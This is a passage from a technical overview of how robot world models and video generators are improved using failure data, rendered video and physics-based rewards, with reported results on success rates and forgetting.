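Two related methods use failures in other ways. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs successes and failures that look alike and trains the model to represent them differently. The model then guides the training of a robot policy, and the robot doesn't need it afterwards. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) copies the movement from a recorded failure into the scene of a successful run and has a world model generate the result. Adding 75 such clips to real recordings helped a separate detector catch 33 of 36 failures, up from 28. Generated failures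 could carry over the world model's errors, so the researchers label each clip by what it shows and remove unusable ones.

### Starting from human video

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their self-improvement study more fully in *Learning from Failure*. The robot learned from corrections that its models proposed and ranked, and its success rate rose from 40% to 81%. People label each attempt as a success or failure. When the system proposes corrections for a failed moment, it draws partly on a similar moment from a successful attempt.

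To check the predictions, Chen and colleagues returned the robot to 30 failed states and carried out some of the proposals. The top-ranked action led to success 19 times, the middle-ranked one 10 times and the lowest-ranked one once. The models' rankings evidently separated good corrections from bad ones, even though the models were first trained on human video.

That training couldn't replace experience on the robot. The robot practised by itself for three hours, making about 400 attempts, of which 72.8% succeeded. Final success on five of the tasks fell from 85.3% to 65.3% without this stage, to 52.0% without the human video, and to 61.3% when the same amount of remote-controlled robot video replaced the human video.

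Human video was clearly the better starting point here, perhaps because it showed more kinds of objects and rooms. But the video came from research datasets of people handling objects, so the result doesn't show that films would work as well.

Some success bias remained. In 8 of the 37 failed attempts examined, a mistake made the task impossible to complete, but 18% of the frames after it still produced a "correction" that the system used for training. These made up about 7% of all the corrections.

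### Computer-generated video

Developers can control what happens in rendered video, and the adapter trained on 100 rendered clips of falling balls improved how one model depicts gravity. Zhao, Ni and colleagues applied the idea to people and camera movement in *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025. They rendered 32,847 videos of still objects and 18,364 of people moving, then further trained an 8-billion-parameter video generator on a mix of these and real video. Human raters judged whether each generated clip followed its prompt without visible faults.

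| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | 9 | 61 |
| Dancing | 30 | 86 |
| Camera circling an object | 20 | 80 |
| Subject on a plain background | 26 | 84 |

The study used only ten prompts per task, but the improvements are large. They concern whether bodies and objects keep their shape, and the study didn't test falls, collisions or grasps.

The main side effect was that the generator copied the look of the rendered clips. Zhao and colleagues reduced this by adding words such as "animated" or "rendered" to the captions. In a test with dance moves, the success rate was 12.5% without these labels and 90% with them. Many of the clips generated without labels showed cartoon-like characters or collapsing bodies. This is good evidence that a label can help a model learn how things move in one kind of video without copying its appearance. It doesn't show that a label for acting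 would work equally well, since acting affects the movement itself.

More training on rendered video helped only up to a point. When rendered video made up half the training data, success rose from 55% after 3,000 training steps to 85% after 10,000, then fell to 80% after 15,000 as rendering faults began to appear. Low-quality rendering halved the success rate for gymnastics. The researchers also trained a second model to reproduce only the artificial look, and subtracted its influence when generating video. In side-by-side comparisons, viewers preferred the corrected version 39% of the time and the uncorrected version 8%.

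Rendered clips can also bring in the conventions of edited video. When Zhao and colleagues used random camera positions, bodies collapsed in 87% of the generated videos. The rate fell to 23% when they used the frontal and following shots that professionals favour. Those shots suit a video generator, but a household robot often sees people from the side or from below.

### Rewards for correct motion

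Instead of showing a model more examples, developers can have it generate videos and reward the ones that obey a physical law. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, do this for objects that fall, fly through the air or slide on a ramp. Software measures φ, how far each point in the picture moves between frames. Under constant acceleration, this distance should change by the same amount every frame, so training minimises

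‖φ(*t* + 1) − 2φ(*t*) + φ(*t* − 1)‖².

An object that moves 5, 10 and then 15 pixels gives 15 − 2 × 10 + 5 = 0, which is a perfect result. An object that vanishes also gives 0, because nothing moves. Earlier training with rewards had produced vanishing objects, so Le and colleagues guard against this with a second term that compares V-JEPA 2's representations of the generated video and a simulation.

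The formula also gives zero when gravity is too weak. An object that moves 1, 2 and then 3 pixels gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, so a ball could fall as it would on the Moon and still pass. Only the comparison with the simulation, where gravity is 9.81 m/s², could correct the speed. Le and colleagues report that their method produced smoother and more plausible motion than earlier methods did for all five kinds of movement they tested, including at heights and speeds outside the training range. Their scenes were simulated, with a fixed camera and a still background.

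Other rewards also have loopholes. *PhysRVG* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for following the correct path tended to generate simple straight movements and avoid collisions, so its developers added a collision term to the reward. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of further training, warns that common rewards favour sharp, stable pictures and so discourage movement. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a video model for robots that was trained with six rewards, including one that encourages motion to keep the videos from freezing.

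Rewards that compare a generated video with a single real recording have a different weakness. *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its reward can give a lower score to a plausible outcome that differs from the recording. This may matter little for a falling ball, which has only one correct path, but it matters more for a person who is offered a cup and might take it, wave it away or not notice it. If the recording shows the person taking the cup, the reward will favour that reaction over the others.

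### What a correction can damage

Researchers have run some checks for forgetting, mostly on robot tasks. The clearest loss appeared in Xu and colleagues' RoboCasa tests. They trained *Cosmos Policy* on altered grasping runs, then tested it on a drawer and a double door, which those runs didn't include. Each result is the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Version | Opening a drawer | Closing double doors |
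|---|---|---|
| Released model | 28 | 30 |
| After 5,000 training steps | 17 | 23 |
| After 20,000 training steps | 26 | 29 |
| After 5,000 steps, without imitating failed actions | 20 | 30 |

The 5,000-step model in the second row had the largest gap in scores between ordinary and altered actions, and was also the worst at the tasks. Part of the drop in performance came from *Cosmos Policy*'s design, in which one network both predicts outcomes and proposes actions. Training it on a failure teaches it to predict what goes wrong, but also to repeat the mistake. Leaving the failed actions out of the imitation training restored performance on the doors completely, but on the drawer only slightly. Longer training also recovered most of the lost performance, so a developer who tested only one version could reach the wrong conclusion.

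Even ordinary fine-tuning can lower a model's performance. In the LIBERO tests, further training on the official data alone reduced average task success from 98.65% to 96.80%. Adding CureWM's failures reduced it further, but by less. Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added alternative movements to the training of a model that turns predicted video into robot actions, and its success on its original tasks fell from 97.8% to 92.2%. A version that received only the current scene and the predicted video benefited much more from the same data, with success on four new tasks rising from 21.5% to 84.0%.

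*Beyond the Happy Path* also reports slightly worse predictions for successful holds after training on failures. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, a second round of self-improvement didn't lower success on any of the five tasks tested. The gravity adapter does no permanent damage because engineers can remove it, but it could still affect other predictions while it is switched on.

None of these checks measures whether the model still predicts human behaviour as well as before. Months of training on grippers and blocks could weaken something useful the model learned from films, such as how somebody reaches for a cup, without affecting any score for moving objects.

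### Correcting what a model expects of people

The corrections for robots described so far all concern objects. The closest social examples change who appears in generated video rather than how people behave. For instance, shifting the text embedding made Open-Sora show more female doctors.

CureWM's approach would be hard to apply to interactions with people. A simulator can return a cup to exactly the same position to test a weaker grip, but a person can't be reset in this way, because someone who has just dropped a cup will watch the robot more closely next time. Simulated people could be reset, but their reactions might be as artificial as an actor's.

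Researchers could instead vary the robot's action at random across many people. In half of the handovers, the robot would let go of an unbreakable cup at first touch, and in the other half it would wait for a pull. Some people would be watching the robot and others would be reading or talking, but on average the people in the two halves would be alike, so the model would have to use the robot's timing to predict who drops the cup.

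Estimating a fumble rate of about 30% to within 5 percentage points would take

1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 320 handovers

for each combination of timing and attention, or about 1,300 for two of each. That is feasible for a large laboratory, and small compared with the video that these models already use. Getting natural behaviour would be harder, because people who know that a robot is about to hand them a cup will probably pay attention to it. The recordings would have to come from people who had worked alongside the robot for long enough to stop watching it.
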